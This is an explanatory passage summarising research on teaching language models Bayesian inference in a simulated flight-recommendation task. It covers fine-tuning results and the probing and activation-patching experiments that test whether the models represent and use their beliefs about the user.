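Authorship has a right answer for each text but no known posterior. *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2025) uses a task with a known posterior. A simulated user picks one of three flights in each of five rounds, and the model tries to recommend the flight the user will pick. The user gives a hidden weight of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1 to each of four features: departure time, duration, number of stops and price. The user picks the flight with the highest weighted sum. Excluding the user who gives every feature a weight of 0, there are 5⁴ − 1 = 624 possible users.

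The ideal assistant begins by giving all 624 users the same probability. After each choice, it rules out the users who would have chosen differently and rescales the rest. For a smaller example, take two features, price and duration, and weights of −1, 0 or 1, which allow eight users. On a scale from 0 to 1, flight A has a price of 0.2 and a duration of 0.7, while flight B has a price of 0.8 and a duration of 0.2. If the user picks A, four users remain:

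| Weight on price | Weight on duration | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −1 | −0.9 | −1.0 |
| −1 | 0 | −0.2 | −0.8 |
| −1 | 1 | 0.5 | −0.6 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.2 |

Each now has a probability of 1/4. The average weight on price is −0.75 and the average weight on duration is 0.25, so the assistant is fairly confident that the user wants a cheap flight but has little information about the user's preference on duration. It scores each new flight with these averages and recommends the flight with the highest score.

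In the full task, the assistant was right 58% of the time after one round and 81% after five. The eight language models that Qiu and colleagues tested without extra training were right 37% to 58% of the time after five rounds, and most barely improved after the first round.

They then fine-tuned three of the smaller models in two ways. *Oracle teaching* used the flights that users actually chose, and *Bayesian teaching* used the ideal assistant's recommendations, including the wrong ones. After five rounds, Gemma-2-9B was right 61% of the time with oracle teaching and 76% with Bayesian teaching. A likely reason is that in early rounds the user's choice depends on preferences that nobody could yet infer, while the assistant's guess always follows from the evidence so far.

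Fine-tuning also improved accuracy on tasks outside the training data. On hotel recommendations, Gemma's accuracy was 37% without fine-tuning, 53% with oracle teaching and 66% with Bayesian teaching. On a shopping task with real products, it was 54%, 61% and 73%.

Qiu and colleagues also prompted the models to rate the user's preferences from 1 to 5, and calculated recommendations from these ratings. The calculated recommendations were generally more accurate than the models' direct ones, an early sign that the models had more information about the user than their direct recommendations reflected.

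### From a decoded belief to a recommendation

In *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues looked for the cause inside the same models. They set four requirements for a Bayesian decision-maker: it must act like the ideal assistant, represent the assistant's beliefs, use those beliefs, and compute its choice from them correctly. These are the main results for Gemma-2-9B:

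| Requirement | Measure | Bayesian teaching | Oracle teaching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act | Agreement with the ideal assistant's recommendation | 0.84 | 0.69 |
| Represent | KL divergence of the decoded belief after four rounds | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Represent | KL divergence of the decoded belief after five rounds | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| Use | Balanced accuracy after a change of belief | 0.77 | 0.52 |
| Compute | Agreement when the assistant's formula uses the decoded belief | 0.86 | 0.78 |

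The first row counts a recommendation as correct if it matches the ideal assistant's, even if the user chose another flight. The models' errors also differed. When the Bayesian-taught model's recommendation did not match the ideal assistant's, the model gave an average probability of 52% to the assistant's second choice and 17% to the assistant's last choice. The oracle-taught model gave them 48% and 26%.

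These choice probabilities can't show whether a model is too certain about the user, because the comparison with the assistant depends on an assumption. Both models gave their top flight a probability of more than 0.70 on average, against 0.46 for the assistant, which made them look overconfident. Tsvilodub and colleagues made the assistant's probability for a flight proportional to exp(β × expected value), where β sets how strongly it favours better flights. The 0.46 comes from β = 1, but β = 4 matched the models best.

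For the second requirement, the researchers trained linear probes to recover the assistant's belief about each feature, as probabilities for the five possible weights. Probes on the Bayesian-taught model had a KL divergence of 0.25, compared with 0.62 to 0.77, depending on the feature, for a uniform guess after four rounds. This is a large improvement but far from an exact posterior. The probes recovered almost nothing from the original Gemma.

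The decoded beliefs became much too sharp when some of the user's choices were random. With three random choices, the KL divergence for the Bayesian-taught model was 0.58. Raising each decoded probability to the power of 0.2 and rescaling reduced the divergence to 0.059. With two options, this correction would turn a probability of 0.90 into 0.61. The decoded probabilities were therefore roughly right about which weights were more likely, but the differences between them were much too large. The researchers suspect that the error came from the probes, whose scale was fitted to consistent users, so the result doesn't establish that the model itself was overconfident.

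To test whether the models use the decoded beliefs, they averaged the activations from 500 examples in which the assistant held a strong belief, such as a preference for cheap flights. They blended this average into the model's activations in eight layers, at 33 token positions after the user's fourth choice. The model should then change its recommendation whenever the assistant would, and otherwise keep it. Balanced accuracy weights these two kinds of case equally, so a model that never changes its recommendation scores 0.5.

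The Bayesian-taught model scored 0.77, and a random vector of the same size had almost no effect. Editing a single position at a single layer also had no effect, which suggests that the belief is spread widely. In the upper layers, probes could still decode the belief, but changing it no longer affected the recommendation. The oracle-taught model scored only 0.52. However, the researchers had chosen the size and location of the edit for the Bayesian-taught model, so the oracle-taught model might use its beliefs somewhere else.

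They also swapped belief vectors between the models. Giving the oracle-taught model the Bayesian-taught model's vectors raised its balanced accuracy from 0.52 to 0.61, and the reverse swap lowered the Bayesian-taught model's accuracy from 0.77 to 0.61. The Bayesian-taught model's better beliefs explain part of the difference in accuracy, but the oracle-taught model also makes less use of the beliefs it is given.

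The last requirement gives the clearest comparison of how the two models use their beliefs. The researchers put each model's decoded belief into the ideal assistant's formula and used the result to choose the flight. This raised agreement with the assistant by only 0.02 for the Bayesian-taught model and by 0.09 for the oracle-taught model, so the Bayesian-taught model was already choosing almost as well as its decoded beliefs allowed. The same contrast held in Llama-3.1-8B, with gains of 0.03 and 0.10, but not in Qwen-2.5-7B, where the gains were 0.07 and 0.06.

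When the decoded belief was closer to the assistant's, the model's probabilities for the three flights were no closer to the assistant's. This need not conflict with the patching results, because very different beliefs can lead to the same choice. In the example with two features, the average weights are −0.75 for price and 0.25 for duration. A reader who estimated the price weight at −0.30 would be badly wrong about the user but would still recommend the cheaper of two flights of similar length. And when two flights have nearly equal value, a small error in reading their details can change the choice even if the belief is exact.

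The Bayesian-taught model may not keep a running posterior the way the assistant does. Tsvilodub and colleagues blocked some of its attention so that evidence could pass only from one round to the next, and agreement with the assistant fell from 0.84 to 0.56. When they instead let the model use all the earlier choices together for the final recommendation, agreement fell only to 0.68. This suggests that the model gathers much of the evidence again when it makes the final recommendation, although both restrictions reduced agreement.

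### Information, calibration and use

Both Laubrock and Tsvilodub et al. found models that answer worse than their activations would allow, but they decoded different things. Laubrock's probes were trained on the true labels, so they show only that the information was available. The flight probes were trained to predict an exact posterior, but still needed a large correction when users became less predictable.

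A model's answers can also be miscalibrated when its activations contain the information it needs. Post-training caused most of the models in Laubrock's study to go from responding too weakly to the stated base rate to responding too strongly, while their activations on the texts barely changed. A probe on those activations would have missed this error, because the error arises when the model combines the text with the base rate.

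The interventions also test different things. Laubrock exchanged whole activations between versions of a model, which shows where the versions differ but not which piece of information matters. Tsvilodub and colleagues inserted a particular belief and predicted its effect, which is stronger evidence that the model uses it. But they inserted extreme beliefs and checked only which flight the model was most likely to choose. They didn't test whether moving a belief from 0.6 to 0.7 changes the choice probabilities by the right amount.

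These interventions covered few tasks and no models with more than 12 billion parameters. Laubrock traced the change in authorship judgments in only two models. Inserting a belief about flights had a weaker effect in Llama than in Gemma and almost no effect in Qwen, even though Bayesian teaching had also improved Qwen's recommendations. A model can therefore learn to act more like the ideal assistant without having a belief that researchers can find and change by the same method.
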